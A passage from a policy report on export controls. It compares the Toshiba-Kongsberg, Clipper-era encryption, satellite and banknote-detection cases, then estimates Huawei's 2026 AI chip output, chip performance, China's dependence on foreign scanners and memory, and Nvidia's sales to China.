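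The best-known CoCom case also involved member countries. Around 1980 the Soviet Union learned from an American spy ring that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. To make quieter propellers, the Soviet Union needed large computer-controlled milling machines that could cut the curved blades very smoothly. Its trade agency approached a small Japanese trading firm, which brought in the Toshiba Machine Company. Toshiba Machine supplied the milling machines, and the Norwegian state arms maker Kongsberg supplied the computer controls.

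King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* lists a $17.4 million order from April 1981 for four machines that could move along nine axes at once. The companies downgraded the machines to get them out of Japan without arousing the trade ministry's suspicion, according to The Christian Science Monitor. In 1988 a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives, but only for parts and software they sent later. The three-year limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had expired before the arrests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

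Two firms inside the control system smuggled these machines, so the case is weak evidence about suppliers outside it. It suggests that the Soviet Union could not easily make such machines itself, since it went to a good deal of trouble to get foreign ones.

How much harm the sale did is disputed. The Pentagon claimed that it had helped Soviet submarines escape detection, according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*, and the Reagan administration cited it as a graphic example of damage to Western security. Toshiba replied that the Soviets already had French equipment for the purpose, according to Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. Toshiba had an interest in saying so, but evidence from Norwegian police gives the argument some support. Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* says the police reported that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet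 Union 140 advanced milling machines over ten years, along with Kongsberg controls, and that much of this equipment went to military plants. The Soviet navy had also begun to launch quieter submarines before Toshiba's machines arrived.

The control had probably failed before Toshiba's sale made it famous. The number of machines is the only part of the outcome that anyone measured with much precision. Nobody outside the two navies could say how much quieter the propellers became, or how many of the 140 machines could have cut them as well as Toshiba's did. After the scandal, Japan and Norway tightened their controls. A document in the CIA's archive presents this as a better remedy than trade sanctions against the companies.

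### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s the US government tried to preserve its ability to read encrypted messages through a built-in control at home and limits on exports.

The built-in control was the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption chip that the National Security Agency designed and the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. Each chip contained its own secret key, and two government agencies each kept half of a copy. At the start of a call, the telephones established a temporary key to encrypt the conversation. Each chip also sent a short block of data containing the temporary key, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves of the chip's key, decrypt the block and listen to the call. To stop users from leaving the block out, the receiving chip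 was designed not to work unless the block passed a check.

The computer scientist Matt Blaze described a way round this in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). The check was only 16 bits long, so it had 65,536 possible values. A modified device, which would count as a counterfeit, could try random blocks until one passed, then encrypt the call normally while sending a block that was useless to the police.

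Few people needed the trick, because private use of Clipper was voluntary and anyone who wanted strong encryption without a government key could get it, for example from the free program PGP, available since 1991. Hardly anyone outside government bought Clipper telephones, and by 1996 the administration had moved on to other schemes. Sales were low partly because substitutes existed and partly because buyers distrusted Clipper. A foreign company had little reason to buy a telephone whose key the US government held, even if it had no alternative in mind. It is hard to tell how much each reason mattered, because Clipper always had competitors.

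The export limits were based on key length. Each additional bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a computer that tests a billion a second can try them all in about 18 minutes. With a 56-bit key, the same computer would need more than two years. Before 1996, products with keys longer than 40 bits were on the State Department's munitions list, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. In late 1996 the administration moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department and used export permission to encourage a built-in control. The department allowed a manufacturer to export 56-bit software if it submitted a plan to develop products with "recovery features", which would let somebody other than the user obtain the key.

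Foreign programmers could write encryption software too. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a George Washington University survey, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used one of five strong methods with keys longer than the 56-bit standard. The researchers judged foreign and American products to be of similar quality on average, based on examples one research partner had bought or downloaded over several years.

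The count has some weaknesses as evidence. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls, partly funded it. The researchers found most new products through web searches and did not measure how many people used each one. An earlier government study, which Hoffman and colleagues summarise, concluded in 1996 that American software still dominated world markets. It also found that some foreign products were less secure than labelled, and that customers could not tell the difference.

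Those weak foreign products hurt American companies but did little harm to the control's purpose. If a customer bought a foreign program that claimed to be strong but wasn't, an American firm lost the sale, but the National Security Agency could still read the messages. Counting substitutes without testing them therefore overstates the security failure.

The commercial damage could still extend beyond encryption. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, got into Internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. A presidential advisory committee, whose report Hoffman and colleagues reproduce, reported that Brokat had half the European market by 1998, although encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue.

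On 14 January 2000 the government substantially relaxed its limits on encryption exports. It kept a review of products before their first sale, reporting after export, and its power to examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern (Bureau of Export Administration, *2001 Foreign Policy Report*, 2001). The foreign availability test had no formal role in the decision. Encryption items that came off the munitions list in 1996 were exempt from mandatory review under the test, so the existence of 805 foreign products did not require the government to make a ruling.

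The encryption export rules were also under pressure at home. Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* covers bills in Congress to loosen the rules and lawsuits arguing that they violated freedom of speech. Online commerce was growing too, and American businesses wanted strong security for themselves. Foreign competition gave all these critics a good argument, but it is impossible to know whether the rules would have survived without that competition.

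Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar repeated the survey in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016), when some American and British officials were again asking for access to encrypted messages. They found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States, which indicates that a law requiring American companies to build in government access would leave users with hundreds of alternatives. The foreign total was lower than in the earlier survey, but this doesn't mean that the supply had shrunk, because neither survey was complete and many of the older products had disappeared.

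### Commercial satellites after 1999

Only a few companies can build large communications satellites. Each satellite takes years to make, and its parts have to survive radiation for more than a decade without repair. If manufacturing difficulty protects technology controls, it should have protected the controls on these satellites.

In the 1990s, presidents moved commercial communications satellites from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's less restrictive list. Congress reversed this after investigations into whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets when they examined failed launches. All of these satellites had to return to the munitions list by 15 March 1999, the department told Congress.

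The rule also covered American parts inside foreign satellites. A European manufacturer that used a single part from the munitions list needed US permission to launch the satellite on a Chinese rocket, which the US government had stopped giving. The French manufacturer that became Thales Alenia Space responded by building satellites that it advertised as "ITAR-free", meaning free of parts covered by the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations. Chinese rockets launched several of them, including Chinasat 6B in 2007.

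Thales Alenia's "ITAR-free" satellites were less independent of American parts than the label suggested. In 2013 the American component maker Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million to settle State Department charges over unlicensed exports, including electronics that had ended up in these satellites. Thales Alenia dropped the ITAR-free line around the same time. A control on parts can restrict a foreign maker that still needs them, but here the government took years to enforce it, and by then the satellites were in orbit.

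The American share of world revenue from building satellites fell from roughly 60 per cent in the late 1990s to roughly 40 per cent by the middle of the next decade, according to industry figures. Manufacturers blamed the munitions list. The timing fits their explanation, and foreign customers had good reason to avoid a supplier that might need months to get permission even to discuss a technical problem.

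But the ITAR-free line can explain only a little of the drop, since it amounted to a handful of satellites. Demand for satellites also collapsed after the telecommunications boom ended in 2000. Customers placed perhaps twenty large commercial orders a year, so a few contracts could change the percentages a lot. European manufacturers had also merged into larger firms that would have competed harder whatever the export rules were.

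Congress restored the President's authority over satellites in January 2013, and in 2014 the government moved most commercial ones back to the Commerce Department's list. American manufacturers could again sell to friendly customers more easily, but the ban on exports to China, the control's original target, remained. The reversal is therefore evidence that a broad control had done more harm than good among allies, not that denying satellites to China had failed.

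### Banknote detection in copiers and printers

Colour copiers, and later scanners and home printers, made it possible to forge banknotes without a printing press. Central banks responded by persuading manufacturers to build in a control. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, a group of central banks, developed software that recognises a protected banknote in an image and stops the user from copying or editing it. In 2004 the group announced that several makers of computer equipment and software had adopted the system voluntarily, including Adobe, which had added it to its image-editing program Photoshop. Many colour copiers also detect a pattern of five small rings on banknotes, which the computer scientist Markus Kuhn noticed in 2002.

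Manufacturers in several countries went along with this even though a rival could have advertised a machine without the feature. The feature hardly affects honest customers, because few people have a legitimate need to print a realistic banknote. No company wanted a reputation for making the machines forgers preferred. In the switching formula, the cost c of this control is close to zero for nearly every buyer, so buyers would gain almost nothing by switching to a substitute.

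Forgers can instead use older equipment, or a free image editor such as GIMP, which doesn't have the detection software. According to the US Secret Service, digital printing accounted for less than 1 per cent of counterfeit notes found in the United States in 1995. By 2013, inkjet and laser printers accounted for almost 60 per cent of the counterfeit money recovered there, by value.

That alone doesn't show that the detection software failed, because the printers had also become much cheaper and more common, and there is no comparable country where manufacturers left the feature out. The amount recovered in 2013 was less than $90 million, compared with more than a trillion dollars in American notes in circulation. Redesigned notes, with inks and threads that a home printer can't reproduce, are partly responsible for that. The software may well have deterred casual forgers, who would try once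 and give up, but nobody has published a measurement of how many.

### Why the outcomes differed

| Control | Makers who could supply a substitute | Difficulty of making it | Who coordinated | Effect of one leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine tools | Several, many of them inside CoCom | High | Sixteen allied governments by 1987, with no penalties | Serious, since one machine can cut propellers for years |
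| Encryption | Hundreds | Low, and copying is almost free | Mainly the United States | Close to total, since anyone can copy the program |
| Satellites | A handful, mostly European | Very high | The United States, through its own parts | Limited to the satellite delivered |
| Banknote detection | Few for copiers, many for software | Moderate for copiers, low for software | Central banks and manufacturers | Small, since one forger prints few notes |

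Advanced milling machines were hard to make, but the Soviet Union needed only one willing seller and seems to have found several. Satellites were even harder to make, and the United States kept some influence over its European competitors because they still needed American parts. In both cases, the government's position depended on both how hard the equipment was to make and how many suppliers it could direct. There were fewer such suppliers than countries that had signed up to the controls.

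The purpose of the control mattered at least as much. Banknote detection is still useful when thousands of printers lack it, because each adds only a little to the harm. But just four machines were enough to defeat the limits on milling machines, if those four were as good as the Pentagon believed. A cap on training resembles the limits on milling machines, because a few exceptions could defeat it too.

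Customers rejected Clipper but barely noticed banknote detection, although both controls were built into the equipment. Banknote detection blocks one act that most people never attempt. Clipper exposed every conversation to possible government access, so any user who cared about privacy had a reason to avoid it. An AI chip that reports on its owner's activity would probably meet resistance closer to Clipper's, especially if a foreign government received the reports.

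### What the cases leave out

Failed controls are better documented than successful ones. The Toshiba sale led to criminal trials, an investigation by a New York law firm and hearings in Congress. If a Soviet factory manager in 1975 could not get a Western machine and used a worse one instead, that produced no such records. Companies that lose sales also have reason to document their losses, and the foreign availability procedure depends largely on their claims. Governments may hold better evidence of success, but much of it is secret. These four cases are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often controls fail, but they help show how controls fail.

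Controls on encryption failed the most clearly of the four, but encryption is also the least like AI chips. Once somebody in Finland or Israel had written a good encryption program, a million people could use it at almost no additional cost, whereas a country that has designed a good AI chip still has to manufacture every copy.

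## How many AI chips China can make, and how good they are

Chinese companies want more AI chips than Huawei can make. In August, Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that Huawei had no more 910Cs to sell. In September, Huawei acknowledged that it was not making enough chips to meet domestic demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap*. For now, supply rather than demand limits how far Chinese chips can replace American ones.

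Huawei doesn't publish its output, so analysts work it out from what they know about the factories.

### From wafers to chips

A fab prints many copies of a circuit on a silicon disc called a wafer, usually 300 millimetres across, then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. Huawei joins two processor dies and some memory in one package to make an Ascend chip. The processor dies set one limit on output:

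chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip.

Memory sets another:

chips = memory stacks × packaging yield ÷ stacks per chip.

Actual output is the smaller of the two.

Suppose that in 2026 SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, gives 10,000 wafers a month to the Ascend 950, Huawei's current series. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively puts SMIC's total advanced capacity (7 nanometres and below, where smaller numbers mean denser circuits) at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) describes a plan to increase this capacity fivefold to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a lower starting point of about 20,000.

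Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that each processor die in the 950 is about 400 square millimetres. About 143 fit on a wafer.

Yield depends heavily on the size of the die, because one defect can ruin it. If defects fall evenly at a density of D per square millimetre,

yield = e^(−D × area).

Epoch AI gives the example of a process on which 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, but only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would. The formula gives about 35 per cent for a die in Huawei's 950 chip and 18 per cent for the larger die in the older 910C, which is probably why Huawei made the 950's dies smaller. However, the 70 per cent is an assumption. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cites estimates of only 5 to 20 per cent for Ascend chips.

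At a 35 per cent yield, 120,000 wafers a year produce about 6 million working dies, enough for 3 million chips. If a fifth of those chips fail in packaging, 2.4 million remain.

IFP cites a SemiAnalysis projection that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, would produce 2.2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in 2026. The 96-gigabyte version of the Ascend 950DT needs four stacks. If Huawei got all of CXMT's stacks, it could make 550,000 of these chips, or 440,000 after packaging losses.

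| Change to the estimate | Limit from processor dies | Limit from memory | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 million | 440,000 | 440,000 |
| Twice as many wafers | 4.8 million | 440,000 | 440,000 |
| Processor yield of 20 per cent | 1.4 million | 440,000 | 440,000 |
| Processor yield of 5 per cent | 340,000 | 440,000 | 340,000 |
| Packaging yield of 60 per cent | 1.8 million | 330,000 | 330,000 |
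| Twice as much memory | 2.4 million | 880,000 | 880,000 |

Estimated chip output depends most on the supply of memory. Doubling the number of wafers does not change the estimate, and the processor yield matters only if it is near the bottom of the published range. But Huawei can avoid the memory limit by designing a chip that uses a more ordinary kind of memory, and output of that chip would depend on the number of wafers and the yield.

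Annual chip output also lags behind capacity. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend processor, compared with about three at TSMC for similar processes. At that pace, a wafer that SMIC starts in May becomes a finished processor the following year.

### The competing figures for 2026

Huawei's reported target of about 750,000 chips covers a single model, the Ascend 950PR. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei planned to ship most of them in the second half of the year.

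Epoch AI estimated how many chips across the whole Ascend range Huawei could make with the memory from each source. Its total was 1.5 million for 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It then converted the chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak processing speed, and got 880,000. The last column below divides that figure among the models, counting a 950 as about half an H100.

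| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary low-power memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stacks, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 | 40,000 |

About two-fifths of the computing power in this estimate depends on foreign memory. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative because it inferred them partly from unusual jumps in two memory distributors' revenue.

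Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. If it ships the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI estimates, that is only $8,000 per chip, while Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the 950DT. Perhaps most Ascends sell for much less than the 950DT, the revenue forecast is out of date, or Huawei will ship fewer chips than Epoch AI estimates.

Fedasiuk and Torres, writing for the American Enterprise Institute in April 2026, counted chipmaking machines instead. China cannot buy EUV scanners, but it has several hundred older ones that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese companies bought about 90 of the most capable DUV scanners in 2024 alone, each able to expose up to 2.4 million wafers a year. They conclude that those 90 could support production of several million wafers at the 7-nanometre level, and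 that all of China's scanners together will almost certainly be able to print millions of high-end dies in 2026.

The number of DUV machines limits how many advanced wafers China can make. An advanced wafer goes through more than 80 printing steps, and DUV machines have to repeat a dozen or so of them two to four times, for a total of roughly 100 exposures. At that rate, 90 machines running day and night could finish about 2 million wafers a year, or more if other scanners printed the easier layers. That is almost three times SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity, but many of the machines presumably make other products.

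Huawei would also end up with fewer chips than dies, because each Ascend uses two. Fedasiuk and Torres say Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies, which would make 800,000 Ascends. With the yield assumed above, SMIC would need only about 2,700 wafers a month to meet that target. So the institute could well be right about the dies even if Huawei can't get enough memory to use them all.

IFP reported the lowest of the well-known figures, that Huawei would make 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026. Analysts' forecasts for Huawei ranged from the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300, a current flagship chip, while IFP expected American companies to make the equivalent of 6.89 million. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's output to fall by more than half from 2025, while Bloomberg expected it to rise by about two-thirds.

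In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited the 1 to 2 per cent as a share of what "the United States" produces. But IFP counted chips that American companies design, the vast majority of which TSMC makes in Taiwan. The figure also leaves out Huawei's Chinese competitors. With an allowance for them, IFP puts the Chinese total at 167,000 B300-equivalents, or 2.4 per cent. IFP's estimate dates from October 2025, before the 950 series went into production.

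Much of the disagreement comes from using different units. IFP counts a B300 as about 3.8 H100s, so Epoch AI's total for Huawei comes to roughly 230,000 B300-equivalents, or 3.4 per cent of IFP's American total. Epoch AI compares Huawei with Nvidia alone and gets just under 4 per cent. Its estimate is probably higher than IFP's mainly because it includes 750,000 950PRs that need no high-bandwidth memory.

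Whether one counts chips or computing power makes a much bigger difference. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, so Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips but less than a twenty-fifth as much computing power. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents would still be a great deal of computing power.

Huawei said in September that customers had deployed more than 1,000 "supernodes" of 910C chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has the full 384 chips, that is more than 384,000 chips. This is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei made 610,000 910Cs by the end of 2025, but the supernode figure is Huawei's own claim about its sales.

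Buyers outside China can count on getting very few of these chips so far. Huawei is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. Huawei's technology chief for Europe says in Lupa.cz's *Opačný efekt sankcí, Čína vytvořila vlastní AI čipy a podíl Nvidie klesá* that the company has no current plan to sell AI chips there because it has to serve China first.

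### How the chips compare

Chipmakers quote peak speed in PFLOPS (10^15 operations per second). A chip's peak speed is usually about twice as high with 4-bit numbers as with more precise 8-bit ones. The dates and figures below for Huawei come from its September 2026 roadmap, as Tom's Hardware reported it. The 960 chips are still only planned.

| Chip | Available | Peak speed (PFLOPS) | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
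|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 2 at 8 bits | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 2 at 8 bits | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 13.5 at 4 bits | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Nvidia VR200 (Rubin) | Late 2026 | 35 at 4 bits for training | 288 GB | 22 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 1 at 8 bits, 2 at 4 bits | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 at 8 bits, 2 at 4 bits | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
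| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 at 8 bits, 4 at 4 bits | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 960PR | Mid-2027 | 2 at 8 bits, 8 at 4 bits | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s |

Analysts disagree widely about how good the 950 series is. Tom's Hardware puts the 950PR between the H100 and the H200, while Feith told senators that it still lags the H100. The H100 and H200 have the same peak speed but different memory, so a chip can fall between them only on memory. The 950PR's memory capacity, 128 gigabytes, is between theirs, but its bandwidth and 8-bit speed are each only about half the H100's.

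The 950DT uses the same processor dies as the other version of the 950 but has better memory, with bandwidth between that of the H100 and the H200. Bandwidth matters most when a finished model is generating an answer, because the chip has to read the model's internal numbers repeatedly. An analyst could reasonably call the 950DT comparable to an H200 for that task. For training, where processing speed matters more, both versions of the 950 belong behind the H100.

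The 950 and the H200 can also look equal if number formats are ignored, since both reach 2 PFLOPS, but the 950 does so at 4 bits and the H200 at 8 bits. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that the 950PR is 2.8 times as fast as Nvidia's H20, but warns that nobody can verify it, because the H20 doesn't support 4-bit numbers natively.

The 950 is slower than Huawei's older 910C. Epoch AI's estimated total implies that each of the 430,000 910Cs is worth about 0.8 of an H100, compared with 0.5 for a 950. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, described this decline as a possible sign that Chinese fabs were struggling to make high-performing chips in quantity. One would also expect slower chips from a company that moved production from TSMC to SMIC and chose smaller dies to protect its yield.

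Both the council and Epoch AI expect Nvidia's lead over Huawei in speed per chip to grow from five to seven times to about 17 times in 2027. According to TrendForce's summary of the council's report, Huawei planned nothing better than the H200 until the 960, which was due at the end of 2027. Huawei has since moved the 960DT forward to the first quarter of that year. If it arrives on time, it will match the H200's 8-bit speed and have twice the bandwidth, but Nvidia's VR200 will be about nine times as fast as the 960DT at 4 bits. It is unclear whether Huawei can make many of them that early.

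### Price, power and clusters

By September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT, 20 to 50 per cent more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). The Straits Times puts the increase at 60 per cent. If a 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumed, a $40,000 B300 does 3.4 times as much 4-bit work per dollar and provides the same bandwidth per dollar. If a 950DT costs $37,255, the B300 does about 6.3 times as much work and provides about 1.9 times as much bandwidth per dollar. Chinese companies can't legally buy a B300, so the comparison shows Huawei's cost disadvantage, not a choice its customers have.

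Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 of its 910C chips through a fast internal network, while Nvidia's comparable system links 72 chips. Huawei's system draws almost four times as much power, according to Tom's Hardware, and IFP calculates that Nvidia's does 2.5 times as much work per watt. Those figures are for the 910C, and the Huawei roadmap reported by Tom's Hardware gives no power figures for the 950 or 960. Inefficiency may matter less in China because it generates several times as much electricity as the United States, according to IFP.

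The successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, can in principle link 8,192 chips, but the one Huawei showed publicly in July 2026 had 1,024. Epoch AI explains that the full system joins eight groups of 1,024 through another layer of switches, and that congestion may slow data sent to a distant chip. By contrast, every chip in Nvidia's 72-chip rack can communicate with every other at full speed.

Developers can build clusters larger than either number by connecting several of either company's systems over slower networks. Data leaves an Nvidia rack at about a ninth of the speed it moves inside. Huawei's design could therefore have an advantage for work that spreads well over thousands of chips. Charlie Chan, a Morgan Stanley analyst quoted in The Straits Times, argues that better packaging, networking and software are already narrowing the effective gap. Epoch AI thinks this is plausible but unproven,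 because Huawei hasn't published the network measurements needed to settle it. Nvidia's software is also more mature, so Ascend chips probably fall further short of their peak speed in practice than Nvidia's chips do.

### What China still needs from abroad

The Dutch government has kept EUV scanners out of China since 2019, so SMIC has to use DUV scanners. DUV light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV, so the finest patterns take several exposures. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 per cent.

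SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only about 20 per cent denser. Most of the improvement Huawei has promised by 2028 must therefore come from larger dies or more dies in each package, which increases the number of chips that fail.

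High-bandwidth memory may be the harder problem in the next two years. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks of it before American controls stopped this in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

Even that may be optimistic, because Epoch AI assumed that CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC, would supply enough high-bandwidth memory for 240,000 chips in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), published late in the year, reports that no Chinese company can yet make this memory in volume. CXMT is reportedly doing trial runs of one type, and Huawei sells chips with memory of its own design but won't name the manufacturer. Without those 240,000 chips, Epoch AI's total for 2026 would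 drop only from 880,000 to about 760,000 H100-equivalents. The effect on 2027 would be much larger, because the stockpile will no longer fill the gap.

Huawei is also due to present a new memory design at a conference in February 2027, with twice as many data connections in the same area as its Korean rivals' current products. Sky News Arabia's *هواوي تكشف عن شريحة ذاكرة جديدة لمنافسة عمالقة الـ AI*, relaying Bloomberg, cautions that companies often present theoretical designs at such conferences and that it is unclear how far Huawei has progressed towards production.

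China could make far more chips by 2030. Epoch AI considered an optimistic case in which Chinese memory makers increase their output of high-bandwidth memory about eighteenfold from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least 13 times its 2026 output but still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

Any such expansion needs machines, many of the most important of which are foreign. ASML makes about 90 per cent of the world's advanced DUV scanners, and Chinese companies bought 70 per cent of those it sold in 2024. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly agreed in January 2023 to restrict such tools, but the Dutch government didn't extend its controls to more of the advanced DUV machines until September 2024, and Chinese fabs stocked up in the meantime.

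The controls still had large gaps in 2026. Washington restricts many tools based on the buyer or the stated use, so a company that isn't on its list can buy a scanner for older chips and adapt it for newer ones. Feith testified in June that China was still buying equipment from Dutch and Japanese companies, and from American ones that export from plants abroad.

A ban on new scanners would limit growth in output but leave the existing machines running. Those machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does on site, so Fedasiuk and Torres also want to stop ASML from servicing them. The Match Act before Congress would cover servicing as well as sales. Fedasiuk and Torres don't estimate how quickly output would fall without ASML's engineers, and Chinese technicians might keep many machines running for a while.

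The Dutch government can give ASML orders directly. The United States has less power over the company, but the light source in ASML's scanners comes from Cymer, a company in California, so Washington could claim authority over the whole scanner. Fedasiuk and Torres would keep that as a last resort because it would cause a quarrel with an ally. They acknowledge that China might buy the parts separately and assemble a scanner itself, although this would be much harder than buying a complete one.

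China is working on replacements. SMIC has tested a Chinese DUV scanner designed for 28-nanometre chips, and American Affairs expects Chinese toolmakers to come under heavy pressure to get more of their machines into commercial production. IFP thinks developing replacements will take a long time. ASML sold its first scanner of this type in 2003, but TSMC didn't begin 7-nanometre production with a much-improved version until 2018.

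Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack layers of processor circuits to fit in more transistors without having to print them smaller. Huawei began with phone chips in 2026 and intends to use the method in an Ascend chip in 2030. The machines that bond the layers are mostly free of export controls. Besi, the leading maker of one type, got 45 per cent of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 per cent in the first half of the year. Governments have several years to control these machines before the first stacked Ascend is due, but Chinese companies are already buying them, and the Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled its own version in March 2026.

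## What buyers did: sales, import bans and smuggling since 2022

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says his company had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before American export controls shut it out. The research and brokerage firm Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025. It forecast that in 2026 Nvidia's share would fall to about 8 per cent and Huawei's would rise to about 50 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*.

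Huang's figure is a claim about his own company, made while he was arguing for permission to sell more. The 2025 shares are an outside estimate, and the 2026 shares are a forecast from the first half of that year. Bernstein also expected the combined share of all other makers, including AMD and the smaller Chinese firms, to roughly double, from about 20 to about 42 per cent.

The forecast of an 8 per cent share for Nvidia now looks a little low. Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026. If that is half the market by revenue, the whole market is about $24 billion and Nvidia's 8 per cent would be about $1.9 billion. But Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October alone, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That would put its share at 10 per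 cent or somewhat more, which is still a very steep fall.

Huawei's head, Eric Xu, also says that its Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, although the company concedes that Nvidia's share is hard to measure. The Russian outlet ServerNews reported the claim, citing The Register.

### Chips that Washington allowed and Beijing refused

Nvidia lost its sales of the H20, its weaker chip for China, when the US government began requiring a licence in April 2025. Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the government relented three months later. By then, according to ServerNews, the ban had alarmed Chinese officials, and they began pressing companies to switch to domestic chips. Xu admits that Chinese chips are slower than imported ones but says customers can count on getting them. The H20 ban gave buyers good reason to doubt future shipments, and that doubt is part of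 the control's cost c in the switching formula.

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the US government reversed its position on H20 exports, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security risks in the chip. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no "backdoors", meaning hidden ways to monitor or control them from outside. The regulator published no evidence that the H20 had one.

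In November 2025 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Beijing had gone further, with guidance that new data centres with any state funding must use only domestic AI chips. Under the guidance, projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, so the price and quality of American chips made no difference to these buyers.

The H200 was a much better chip than the H20, and the US government licensed it generously. Myre (2026) reports in *Business opportunity or security threat?* that the approved companies included Alibaba and Tencent, both of which the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military. But a US licence did not get the chips through Chinese customs. In June 2026 Huang said that the H200 had not yet brought in any revenue from China. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only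 a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*.

China allowed the first deliveries of H200 chips, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. It decided on imports case by case and allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

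The table combines licensing data from Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO* with figures from CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

| Stage | Chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US approvals, December 2025 to May 2026 | Nearly 900,000, including AMD's | Government data that a congressional committee released |
| Possible Chinese import approvals, July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 | Press report |
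| H200s in storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 | Two unnamed people |
| H200s that several large internet companies obtained | About 10,000 each | One unnamed person |

If five companies got 10,000 chips each, they received about 6 per cent of what Washington had approved.

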